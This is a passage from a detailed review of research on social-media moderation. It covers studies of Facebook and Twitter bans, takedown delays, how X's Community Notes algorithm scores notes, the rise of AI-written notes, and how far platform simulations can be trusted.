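Neither reranking experiment tested whether people believed or shared less misinformation. Partisan hostility and misinformation overlap, but a filter for hostile posts would miss a politely worded false claim about vaccines and demote an accurate post that attacked the other party. The experiments are therefore better evidence that automated demotion can slightly change partisan feelings than that it can stop false claims.

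### Effects that appear only when everyone is treated

Most of these experiments test a measure on only a small fraction of a platform's users, so they cannot show what happens when everyone else responds to it too.

An experiment can miss a large part of a prompt's effect when people need several contacts to convince them. Suppose a user adopts a claim once three contacts share it, and exactly three of the user's contacts believe it. The prompt makes each person who sees it 10% less likely to share. If an experiment shows the prompt to 1% of users, these three contacts will almost certainly not see it, and the user will adopt the claim as before. If the platform shows the prompt to everyone, all three contacts will share the claim only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so the user's chance of adopting it falls by 27%.

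In a tight cluster, the same user might have six contacts who believe the claim. The chance that at least three of them share it would still be above 99%, so the prompt would make almost no difference. Under these assumptions, prompting everyone mainly protects people at the edge of an echo chamber. An experiment that prompted only scattered individuals would miss both the extra protection at the edge and the lack of it inside.

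News sources and other users may react as well. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, because users who became less hostile would share less hostile content and creators would have a reason to write more constructively. Their experiment also could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. But reactions can also make a measure less effective. Followers of a demoted account may find similar posts elsewhere, and its owner may learn to write posts that the classifier does not flag.

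Researchers can capture some of these effects by studying people who influence one another. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) connected 1,265 participants, who rated political statements and could change their connections. It found that messages from a language model can make a network's beliefs more accurate. A platform could go further by treating some whole communities and leaving others untreated. Segregation would make this easier in one respect, because few ties would carry the effects from treated communities to untreated ones. But if the platform consisted mainly of two large political camps, it would have only two communities to compare, and they would differ in politics as well as treatment.

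## What happened when platforms removed posts and banned accounts

A change to a platform's rules affects everyone at once, so researchers cannot observe the same platform without it. They usually estimate what would have happened by fitting a trend to the months before the change and projecting it forward, a method called interrupted time series. If a set of pages was projected to publish 1,000 posts a week but published 490, the estimated effect is −51%. The estimate also includes the effect of anything else that happened at the time, so careful studies add a comparison group that experienced the same events but that the policy did not target.

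### Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation

On 18 November 2020, Facebook took down Stop Mandatory Vaccination, one of its largest anti-vaccine pages. Two weeks later it announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and the accounts that repeatedly posted them, and in February 2021 it extended the policy to vaccines in general. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, 2023) measured what happened after these actions.

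The researchers used public data to identify 114 anti-vaccine and 102 pro-vaccine pages, and 92 anti-vaccine and 8 pro-vaccine groups, and followed them until the end of February 2022. Only administrators can post on a page, while any member can post in a group. The researchers estimated the trend from the year before the removals and used the pro-vaccine pages and groups as the comparison. Engagement is the total number of shares, comments, likes and other reactions.

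| | Posts, compared with the trend | Engagement, compared with the trend | 95% interval for engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | −51% | −27% | −72% to +90% |
| Anti-vaccine groups | −68% | +33% | +5% to +69% |
| Pro-vaccine pages | −28% | −22% | −31% to −12% |
| Pro-vaccine groups | +15% (not significant) | +9% | −3% to +23% |

Nearly a third of the anti-vaccine pages and groups had disappeared by the end of the study, and the number of anti-vaccine posts fell much more than the number of pro-vaccine posts. Yet total engagement in the anti-vaccine groups was a third higher than expected from the trend. These groups had only a third of the expected number of posts, so the average post received about four times as much engagement as it would have without the change.

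The remaining content did not become more reliable. On anti-vaccine pages, a larger share of posts alleged severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines, although the share about conspiracy theories fell. In the groups, the odds that a post linked to a low-credibility site rose by 21%. On pages, these links were no more common overall, but the odds that users engaged with posts containing them were 2.7 times as high as expected from the trend. The political gap between the sites that anti-vaccine and pro-vaccine pages linked to also widened, by 0.37 points on a nine-point scale.

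### Why committed users could still find the content

Broniatowski and colleagues argue that Facebook's design gives a committed community several routes to the same content. Pages link to one another, so followers of one can find others. Different pages and groups post the same link at almost the same time, so copies remain when Facebook deletes one. The news feed promotes posts that attract reactions.

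Facebook weakened some of these routes. The odds that a post on an anti-vaccine page linked to another such page fell by 70%. The odds that a pair of links was coordinated, meaning that different pages or groups had posted them within 33 seconds of each other, fell by 59%. But the pages still formed one connected network, and new groups reconnected clusters of coordinating groups that the removals had separated.

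Facebook's ranking may even have made anti-vaccine posts more visible. Facebook had stopped counting angry reactions in its ranking in September 2020. Angry reactions to these posts then became rarer and other reactions more common, which should have moved the posts up the feed. Broniatowski and colleagues suggest that users and page administrators adapted to the new ranking, though Facebook may also have removed the posts that made people angriest.

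The team also built a simulation of the anti-vaccine pages and groups. It reproduced the later data best when removals shifted demand to the remaining pages and groups instead of reducing it. The effect of the simulated bans on Italian Twitter was only partly offset, but engagement in the real Facebook groups recovered completely.

### Objections to the Facebook study

The result for anti-vaccine pages is nearly uninformative, because its interval includes both a large fall in engagement and a near doubling. The case that removal failed therefore depends mainly on the anti-vaccine groups. But engagement there did not rise significantly more than in the pro-vaccine groups, and the comparison is weak because it included only eight pro-vaccine groups.

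A more serious problem is that the removals began just before the first COVID-19 vaccines became available, so the previous year's trend does not account for how much people would then want to discuss them. Comparing anti-vaccine with pro-vaccine pages solves this only if the vaccines increased interest equally on both sides. If interest grew more among opponents, the policy may have prevented a larger rise in engagement.

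The data also don't show whether many people reacted once or a few people reacted many times. Suppose 10,000 committed members doubled their activity while 10,000 undecided parents stopped seeing the posts. Total engagement would be unchanged, but the policy would have stopped the claims from reaching outsiders, the outcome that matters most in the threshold models. The study is good evidence that removal did not quieten the anti-vaccine community, but much weaker evidence about whether the community's claims reached fewer people elsewhere.

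Some findings changed between the preprint and the published version. The preprint, *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022), reported a significant 37% fall in engagement with anti-vaccine pages and a 52% rise in the groups. It also reported more low-credibility links on pages but not in groups, the reverse of the published result. The preprint used a larger set of 488 pages and groups and a different statistical analysis. In both versions, posts fell sharply but engagement in the groups did not, so those findings are more secure than the ones about links.

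### Twitter's bans after the Capitol riot

The main evidence that bans can work comes from Twitter, which removed about 70,000 accounts, including Donald Trump's, after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Stefan McCabe, David Lazer and colleagues studied the bans in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024), following a panel of 599,686 American users who had posted at least one link during the 2020 election cycle.

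According to the publisher's press release, carried by Scimex as *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, Twitter banned 1,361 members of the panel between 8 and 12 January. They made up about one in 440 of the panel but had shared 24% of its misinformation links. The release reports an average fall of 103 tweets a day containing such links, but gives no daily total for comparison.

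The bans also seem to have affected users whose accounts Twitter did not close. Of these users, 26% had followed someone Twitter banned, and these followers retweeted less misinformation afterwards. Their sharing would not have fallen if they had simply found the same stories elsewhere. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, report that other regular sharers of false claims, such as believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory, left Twitter voluntarily.

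The size of those effects is hard to estimate. Many of the false stories in those weeks claimed that Trump had won the election. Misinformation had stayed common since November, whereas after the 2016 election it had fallen as soon as Trump won. Within two weeks of the riot, Congress had certified Joe Biden's victory and he had taken office. Some users may have stopped sharing stories about a stolen election because the dispute was over, or because the violence had shocked them.

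Comparing followers of banned accounts with other users does not fully solve this problem. The followers were probably already more invested in the election dispute, so their sharing could fall more when it ended, even without the bans. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reliably estimate the size of the effect, and that other bans might have different results.

### When neighbouring communities become more active

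When a platform bans some accounts, similar accounts can gain attention. In *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in more than 400 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from February 2020 to December 2022. They used retweets to sort accounts into 25 communities, then compared each community with its own earlier trend and with a similar community on the other side of the vaccine or political divide.

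Besides the January bans, Twitter introduced two policies on vaccine misinformation. It began removing false posts in December 2020, and in March 2021 it adopted a "five strikes" rule that banned accounts for repeated violations. For the period under the five-strikes rule, the table compares each community's odds of producing a given vaccine tweet, and its retweets per follower, with the trend.

| Community | Odds of producing a vaccine tweet | Retweets per follower |
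|---|---|---|
| Prominent US vaccine sceptics | −22% | +40% |
| Right-wing leaders, including Trump | −64% | +16% |
| Right-wing influencers | 3.6 times as high | +12% |
| Right-wing commentators | 2.7 times as high | +88% |

The two communities with the most obvious targets produced a smaller share of the tweets, while related communities produced a larger share. A study of only the banned accounts would have missed that increase. Across all vaccine-sceptical communities, the share of vaccine tweets rose from about 25% before the policies to about 60% by the end of 2022. The quality of the sites they linked to eventually fell.

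However, a community's share of tweets can rise without the community posting more. If sceptics keep writing 25 vaccine tweets while everyone else's fall from 75 to 17, the sceptics' share rises from 25% to about 60%. Vaccinated people may well have lost interest in the subject, while opponents of vaccine mandates had reasons to keep tweeting about it. A drop in other people's tweets would not explain the rise in retweets per follower, but a growing political fight over mandates might.

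Broniatowski and colleagues consider it implausible that the policy worked but an outside event hid its effect for almost two years. They still describe their results as associations that are consistent with the policy not working, and they do not conclude that moderation caused the increases. Their results are compatible with those of McCabe and colleagues, who studied political misinformation in the weeks around a mass ban. Broniatowski and colleagues studied a single health topic over two years, which was long enough for other accounts to attract the audience.

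The team attributes the difficulty to Twitter's open structure, in which anyone can retweet anyone. By their theory, Twitter should be harder to moderate than Facebook, and Reddit, which is divided into separate communities, should be easier. This ranking fits their reading of earlier studies, but three platforms with different users, rules and topics are too few to test the theory.

### Did the bans drive the camps apart?

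Polarisation on Twitter rose immediately after the January bans and then declined. In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) collected 2.9 million tweets by 1,778 people who had stated their political views in a survey before the bans. They estimated each person's daily political position from the news sites that person shared. To account for the effect of the riot and other news, they applied the same analysis to Reddit accounts that had behaved similarly before January.

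The Twitter users became more extreme straight after the bans, by about the distance between the *Washington Post* and *HuffPost* on the scale of news sites. Over the following year they moved back towards the centre. On Reddit, extremity fell immediately and the longer trend did not change. This difference makes it less likely that the news alone explains the changes on Twitter, though Twitter and Reddit users may have reacted differently to the same news.

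Users may have looked more moderate later partly because some had left. By April 2022, 1,335 of the 1,778 accounts were still active, and conservatives were significantly less likely to have stayed. If the most committed users leave, those who remain look more moderate on average even if nobody has changed their mind. The study measured which side's news people shared, not whether the stories were true.

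### How long posts stay online before removal

Slow removal could explain some disappointing results. In *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) used 2024 records from the European Union's database of moderation decisions to measure how long posts stayed up before platforms removed them. They included only posts removed as illegal, so the figures do not measure misinformation directly. They left out X because its data looked suspicious.

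The audit summarises each platform's delays with an exponential curve. The share of removed posts that were still online t days after publication is about e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average delay. The last column of the table uses this formula to estimate the share still online after one week.

| Platform | Removals studied | Average delay (τ) | Still online after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 31% |
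| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 80% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 92% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 95% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 98% |

To estimate how these delays affect users, the team simulated them in SimSoM, the simulated feed described earlier. When removal took less than nine hours on average, it cut the amount of illegal content and the number of people who saw it by 95% or more. When removal took an average of one day, it cut reach by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, it made almost no difference to the amount of illegal content in circulation.

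Average removal delays make platforms look slower than they are in the cases that matter most. Copyright violations make up 92% of the YouTube removals, and many may involve old videos that few people still watch. For hate speech, YouTube's average delay was 12 days. The simulation also removes popular and obscure posts at the same rate, but users are likely to report popular posts sooner. If platforms remove the most visible posts first, they prevent more exposure than the simulation predicts.

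Most of the delay seems to come before anyone notices the post. Platforms reported a median of less than 24 hours between a notification and a decision in 2024, so a legal deadline that starts when someone reports a post would shorten only a small part of the delay. Faster detection could help much more, which is an argument for automation. But misinformation is often harder to judge than a pirated film, and a platform that acts within hours has less time to correct its detector's mistakes.

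### Bots and people

Automated accounts may respond to moderation differently from people. Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, examined American tweets from 2011 to 2021 that supported any of 81 false claims about cancer, such as that cannabis cures it. They separated bots from people with the detection tool Botometer, then tested for lasting changes after Twitter began three kinds of moderation: removal in 2017, reduced visibility in 2018, and labels and other information in 2020.

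| Measure | Number of bots | Posts by bots | Number of people | Posts by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −84% | −98% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Reduced visibility | −87% | −86% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Labels and information | −72% | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

Karami and colleagues conclude that moderation deterred bots but may not deter people. The result for bots is plausible because detection software can look for signs of automation without judging whether a claim is true. But the estimates for people are too imprecise to rule out an effect. For removal, the standard error implies a 95% interval from about half as many people sharing the claims to almost six times as many.

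The study also lacks bot scores for a third of the accounts, mostly because Twitter had suspended them or they no longer existed. Removal should have affected these accounts most directly, so leaving them out could hide a fall in misinformation from people as well as bots. The study has no comparison group, only a check that Google searches for "cancer" stayed stable. Still, it suggests that a fall in total misinformation can consist largely of fewer bot posts, with little change in what people share.

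### Where banned users and their audiences go

A ban on one platform may move misinformation to another. After November 2020, links to the lightly moderated platforms BitChute, Rumble and Gab became 2.9 times as common on Facebook's anti-vaccine pages and 3.4 times as common in its anti-vaccine groups. YouTube and Twitter were also removing COVID-19 misinformation by then, so Facebook's policy was not the only reason to link elsewhere. These links gave people who stayed on Facebook access to material that its moderators could not remove.

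Buntain and Snegovaya cite studies in which Reddit's bans of racist and fat-shaming communities were fairly effective at limiting such content on Reddit. In a 2021 study, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two other communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that moved to separate websites after Reddit acted against them. They found that both communities had fewer active users, newcomers and posts on the new sites, but that the users who moved from r/The_Donald showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before.

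The smaller audience should limit the spread of misinformation, but people can bring the material back by sharing links. Buntain and Snegovaya cite work by Childs and colleagues, who found that YouTube creators kept extreme videos on BitChute and that ordinary Twitter users shared them. In the simulation by Murdock and colleagues, people who used both platforms brought material back in a similar way.

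Studies of a single platform cannot measure the net effect of bans. Ribeiro told Miller and Hendrix that the research on Twitter's January bans was methodologically strong but gave an incomplete picture, because more sharing on platforms such as Telegram or Gab might have offset the fall in sharing on Twitter. Even if as many posts were shared overall, they would not necessarily reach as many readers, so a complete study would have to follow the audience as well as the banned accounts.

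### What Meta changed in 2025, and how Meta and X moderate now

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. It would also stop demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false, and replace full-screen warnings with a less prominent label. Meta would focus automated detection on illegal content and serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For less serious violations, it would usually wait for a user to report the post before acting.

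In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States as in the previous quarter, along with small rises in bullying and violent content on Facebook. One would expect fewer mistakes when a company makes fewer decisions, so the drop does not show that Meta's software became more accurate. The report did not measure how much misinformation people saw. Meta ended fact-checking only in the United States, so researchers with access to the data could compare the reach of the same false stories there and in countries where the programme continued.

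X stopped enforcing its rules on COVID-19 misinformation in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. Karami and colleagues report that X still has other measures to remove posts and accounts, reduce their visibility and inform users. It also enforces a policy against coordinated fake activity, and has required a small payment from new accounts in some regions to deter bots. Meta also still removes content, reduces its visibility and informs users on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Both companies therefore still moderate automatically, but in the United States they now rely mainly on user-written notes to correct false claims that break no other rule.

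## Community Notes, which needs agreement between opposing camps

Community Notes lets volunteers on X attach short corrections to other people's posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and software shows it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This is a form of automated labelling that needs no misinformation detector, because people judge whether a post is misleading. Twitter started the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch.

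Raters can call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. Every note starts as "Needs More Ratings" and may later become "Helpful" or "Not Helpful". A "Helpful" note appears under the post.

### How the software scores a note

Under a simple vote, the larger or more active camp could attach notes to any post it disliked. X's algorithm prevents this by splitting each rating into parts. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, describe the basic model:

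predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Leniency allows for people who rate everything generously or harshly. The rater's and the note's viewpoints are positions on a single scale, which the software works out from past agreement without knowing anyone's party. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, report that a rater's position on this scale closely matches their politics. The product of the two viewpoints is positive when rater and note are on the same side of zero, and negative when they are on opposite sides. Only the note's helpfulness counts towards showing it, and this is the support that remains after the other parts have explained as much of the ratings as they can.

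Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, the cutoff for showing a note is 0.4, and the same ten people rate two notes. None of them is unusually lenient or harsh. Eight have a viewpoint of +1 and two have a viewpoint of −1. The eight rate note A helpful and the two rate it not helpful, while all ten rate note B helpful.

| | Note A, liked by one camp | Note B, liked by both |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.8 | 1 |
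| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0 | 0.5 |
| Predicted rating from the eight | 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 | 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + (1 × 0) = 1 |
| Predicted rating from the two | 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 | 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 + (−1 × 0) = 1 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

A majority vote would have shown both notes. In the model, the raters' viewpoints fully explain the ratings of note A, so its helpfulness is zero.

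The algorithm also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. In a simplified version of the formula, it adds up what is left of each rating after subtracting the other parts, then divides by the number of ratings plus a constant. If the constant is 2, note B scores 10 × 0.5 / 12, or 0.42, and still passes. With only five ratings, all favourable, it would score 5 × 0.5 / 7, or 0.36, and fail. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on X's Community Notes team, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a note on X effectively needs about ten ratings to appear and five to become "Not Helpful".

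Under the rules that X documented in March 2025, every note that qualifies waits at least 30 minutes to gather more ratings before it appears. The wait can last up to 180 minutes if a second model predicts that the note would soon lose its "Helpful" status.

Some notes lose their "Helpful" status after they appear. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on a false post by an account named Shadow of Ezra. The note became "Helpful" after about three hours. The account then asked its 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and within about a day the note was back to "Needs More Ratings".

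New raters could be especially useful in such a campaign because the algorithm treats people with little rating history as politically neutral, so it does not discount their ratings as partisan. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings, after adjusting for viewpoint, tend to match the estimated quality of notes. In a test on widely rated notes from before the 2024 US election, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy.

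### Why disputed claims often have no note

The notes that pass seem reliable. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and others, which found that 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. But the rule that stops one-sided notes also stops accurate notes that one camp rejects.

Suppose a note corrects a claim that is popular in one of two equally large camps, and everyone in the other camp rates the note helpful. If half of the claim's own camp does too, the camps' average ratings are 1 and 0.5. The note's helpfulness is the midpoint of these averages minus the overall mean, or 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, which is below the cutoff of 0.4. The note passes only if at least 80% of the claim's own camp rates it helpful. At 70%, nobody sees it, including undecided users who might have found it useful. Fewer accurate notes will therefore pass as opinions polarise, even if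 the number of false posts grows.

A rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral election followed this pattern. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes how an influencer posted screenshots of the changing vote count on the Associated Press website as evidence of fraud against the candidate Spencer Pratt. Elon Musk, who owns X, was among those who spread the allegations. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed them, and fact-checkers quickly published articles. Both people and AI programs proposed notes, but none passed.

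A shortage of raters explains only part of the problem. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that 88% of all notes have the status "Needs More Ratings", a share that has hardly changed in three years. Despite its name, this status also covers notes with plenty of ratings but no consensus. In June 2026, 54% of the notes with this status had fewer than ten ratings. Together, these figures suggest that about 48% of all notes had too few ratings and another 40% had enough ratings but too little agreement. More raters would mainly help the first group. Some notes in the second group are doubtless wrong or unnecessary, and the figures don't show how many are accurate.

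Posts that professionals have already debunked better show how many falsehoods the system misses. Mantzarlis (2026) looked up posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 for *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*. Of those on X, 20.5% had a note.

### Before and after a note appears

Notes have a large effect when they appear, according to two studies cited by Miller and colleagues. Slaughter and others (2025) found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and Chuai and others found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 62%. In the second study, the odds that authors would delete their posts were also 103% higher with a note. If 10% of authors would have deleted their posts anyway, a note would raise that share to about 18%.

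Both studies could only measure notes that had won support from opposing camps. A platform that lowered its cutoff to cover more disputed posts should not expect the same effect, because many people sharing those posts would reject the correction. Notes also seem to do little to change users' posting habits. The 2026 study that tested GPT-5.4 on PolitiFact's claims found no detectable reduction in misleading posts by users after they had been corrected.

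Most of these benefits depend on how early the note appears. In *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), the think tank R Street Institute found that the notes that reached a verdict took a median of about six hours to do so. This is presumably measured from when the writer submitted the note, so the delay after the post would be longer. In the election rumours that Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied, about 44% of posts appeared in the first four hours. The table shows how much a note reduces a post's total reposts if it prevents 46% of the reposts that would have come after it.

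| Share of reposts before the note appears | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|
| 25% | 35% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 90% | 5% |

A study that measured only what happened after the note would report 46% in every row.

Limited coverage reduces the overall effect further. If a fifth of false posts receive a note halfway through their spread, total reposts of false posts fall by only about 5%, assuming posts with and without notes are equally popular. The true figure may be higher because widely seen posts attract more raters, and it would also be higher if many authors deleted their posts. In the simulation by Bak-Coleman and colleagues, a nudge that reduced sharing by 5% cut posts by about 15%, partly because it applied to every story from the beginning.

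X has tried to speed up the process. A submission to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, reports that X announced a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025 after critics complained that notes were too slow. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted* that X is also working on alerts for people who liked, replied to or reposted a post before it received a note. These alerts would reach some people who had already seen the post, but not those who read it without reacting.

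### What AI note writers have changed

Since September 2025, developers have been able to run AI programs that propose notes on X, while people continue to rate them. Eight such accounts initially wrote 5–10% of the notes that the public saw each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. By May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote just over half of those notes, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. X itself ran the most productive accounts, and in September 2026 its six accounts wrote 55% of all notes rated "Helpful".

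The number of notes shown per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived, though AI may not account for all of the increase. Of the posts with a "Helpful" note in June 2026, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. People might have written some of those AI notes if AI had not done so first.

Miller and colleagues describe how X's program, the Community Writer, works:

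1. It collects posts that users have asked to have checked, or have questioned in other ways, such as by asking Grok whether they are true.
2. A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a "Helpful" note, and the program drops many of the others.
3. Two versions of Grok research each remaining post and write up to three candidate notes each, unless they conclude that the post needs no correction.
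4. Other models reject drafts that seem unnecessary, poorly sourced or unlikely to win approval.
5. After submitting a note, the program checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it seems likely to fail.

In June, the program produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000 notes, about 3,600 of which reached "Helpful" status. The filtering saves volunteers' time, since the program's notes made up 52% of the notes shown but received only 22% of all ratings.

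AI has made writing notes faster, but people still have to rate them. When X's Community Writer and another writer both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. Yet the R Street Institute, which studied all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026, found that the median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones. The Community Writer may have shortened the wait since then. In June, its notes received 55% of all views of "Helpful" notes, slightly more than their share of the notes. Miller and colleagues attribute the difference to faster writing.

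Studies differ on whether AI notes are more likely than human notes to reach "Helpful" status. The R Street Institute found that 18.0% of AI notes did, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, where a note is more likely to succeed. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. They found that 13.1% of the AI notes reached "Helpful" status, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. The AI notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score.

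To compare quality more fairly, Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 individual ratings. The table gives their model's predicted ratings for each political group, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| Neutral | 0.79 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| Right-leaning | 0.73 | 0.74 | +0.01 |

Right-leaning raters liked the AI notes about as much as the human ones, while everyone else liked them more. The gap between left and right was therefore wider for AI notes, at about 0.11 compared with 0.03 for human notes. Under X's scoring rule, support mainly from one side does less to help a note pass. The AI notes' advantage was clearer for claims about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, than for posts about AI-generated content.

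X's limits on AI writers also reward avoiding the most disputed posts. A program with a 10% success rate can submit 50 notes a day, while one with a 20% rate can submit 500. The success rate is the share of notes rated "Helpful" minus the share rated "Not Helpful", so a writer can raise it by avoiding subjects on which the camps won't agree. The Community Writer does this in its second step, which selects posts by their chance of receiving a "Helpful" note. AI could therefore keep adding notes while doing little to counter rumours like the one in Los Angeles.

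For the same reason, the R Street Institute may be too optimistic in suggesting that X could nearly double the number of corrections by directing raters to notes by the most successful writers. Of the AI notes that received a verdict, 88.8% were rated "Helpful", but raters have already failed to agree on many of the notes still waiting for one.

X created Community Notes partly so that the company would no longer decide what counted as misinformation. DiResta argues that X has now taken back much of that power. X's Community Writer uses the same public interface as other AI writers, but X can search its own posts and run Grok without paying for access, whereas outside developers cannot. Volunteers can still reject anything the Community Writer proposes, but they can only approve corrections that somebody has written, and it now writes most of those they approve.

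### Notes on Meta's platforms and TikTok

Meta initially built its version, which replaced its American fact-checkers, on X's published algorithm, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025). In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) cites Meta's figures of more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 published notes after a year and a half. Over 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026. Mündges points out that Meta has published about one note for every 28 contributors, and that people may lose interest if their notes never appear.

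Meta now publishes an average of 240 notes a day and says that it labels twice as many posts as its fact-checkers did. Figures from Miller and colleagues imply about 250 a day for X in June. Yet Mantzarlis found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP had debunked, compared with 20.5% on X. Part of the gap may arise because Meta spreads its notes over Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but many of them must also be on posts that professional fact-checkers would not have chosen. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York.

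Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes from a single month for *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*. About a quarter concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a claim. Agreement between camps shows that people on both sides find a note helpful, but it does not guarantee that the note corrects anything false.

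In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, where they may eventually replace professional fact-checking. *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the board urged Meta to keep both notes and fact-checking, warning that notes alone could not adequately replace fact-checking and might lead to real-world harm.

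Neither Meta nor TikTok, which has introduced a similar feature called Footnotes, has matched X's openness about data, as Indicator has noted. X publishes its notes and ratings, so outsiders can count the notes that failed and see who rejected them. Meta's public page shows only about 40 successful notes from the previous 24 hours, although the Oversight Board says the company promised data comparable to X's. Without the rejected notes, researchers cannot tell whether a false post on Facebook has no correction because nobody wrote one or because one camp voted it down.

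## How far simulation results can be trusted on real platforms

Simulations are most useful for measures that no platform has tried, but such measures have no real results to compare with the simulation. Researchers therefore have to judge a model by how well it matches things that have already happened. How close the match must be depends on the model's purpose. Larooij and Törnberg use "operational validity" to mean that a model is accurate enough for its intended use, even if it is unrealistic in other respects.

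### What a model should match

The easiest test of a model is whether it reproduces overall statistics, such as the number of posts per day, but passing this test is weak evidence that the model can predict the effect of a ban. Suppose a platform has 1,000 low-quality reshares a day, and 400 of them are of posts by five accounts. One model assumes that followers of a banned account don't replace the lost reshares, while another assumes that they replace half of them with reshares of other low-quality posts. Both models can match the 1,000 daily reshares before a ban, but if the platform bans the five accounts, the first predicts 600 reshares a day and the second predicts 800.

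Only data from a real ban could show which model is closer to reality, so a harder test is whether a model fitted to data from before an intervention reproduces what happened afterwards. Even then, researchers who know the outcome can keep adjusting the model until it fits. If they try 20 versions, each with an independent 5% chance of matching by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will match. In the hardest test, researchers publish their prediction before they know the result.

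None of the models in the table has faced that last test.

| Model | Match with overall statistics | Match with a real intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Törnberg; Lomasto and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested |
| Coscia and Rossi | Distribution of opinions, moderately well | Not tested |
| Murdock and colleagues | Several patterns of ordinary posting | Not tested |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Number of posts | Not tested |
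| Verdolotti and colleagues | Mix and concentration of activity, but not its speed | Not tested |
| Pisani and colleagues | Retweets and diversity, and segregation less well | Only the direction of one effect: chronological feeds reduce engagement |
| Broniatowski and colleagues (Facebook) | Activity of anti-vaccine pages and groups | Yes, but the team chose the best version afterwards |

Verdolotti and colleagues write that their simulator reproduces observed moderation outcomes, but those outcomes come from deleting users from Twitter's records, not from a real ban. The Facebook simulation is the only one in the table that researchers compared in detail with a real removal policy, and even that comparison is hard to interpret because the vaccines arrived at the same time.

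Pisani and colleagues cite a study in which language models predicted the results of survey experiments about as accurately as human forecasters did, but overestimated the size of the effects. Participants in a survey experiment usually answer alone, so this accuracy does not show that a simulation can predict how a claim spreads between people.

### A review of simulations with language models

In March 2025, Larooij and Törnberg searched a publication database for their critical review, looking for simulations in which language models play users who interact with each other. They kept 35 studies, on subjects ranging from wars to shopping. Eight examined how things such as false news or emotions spread through a network.

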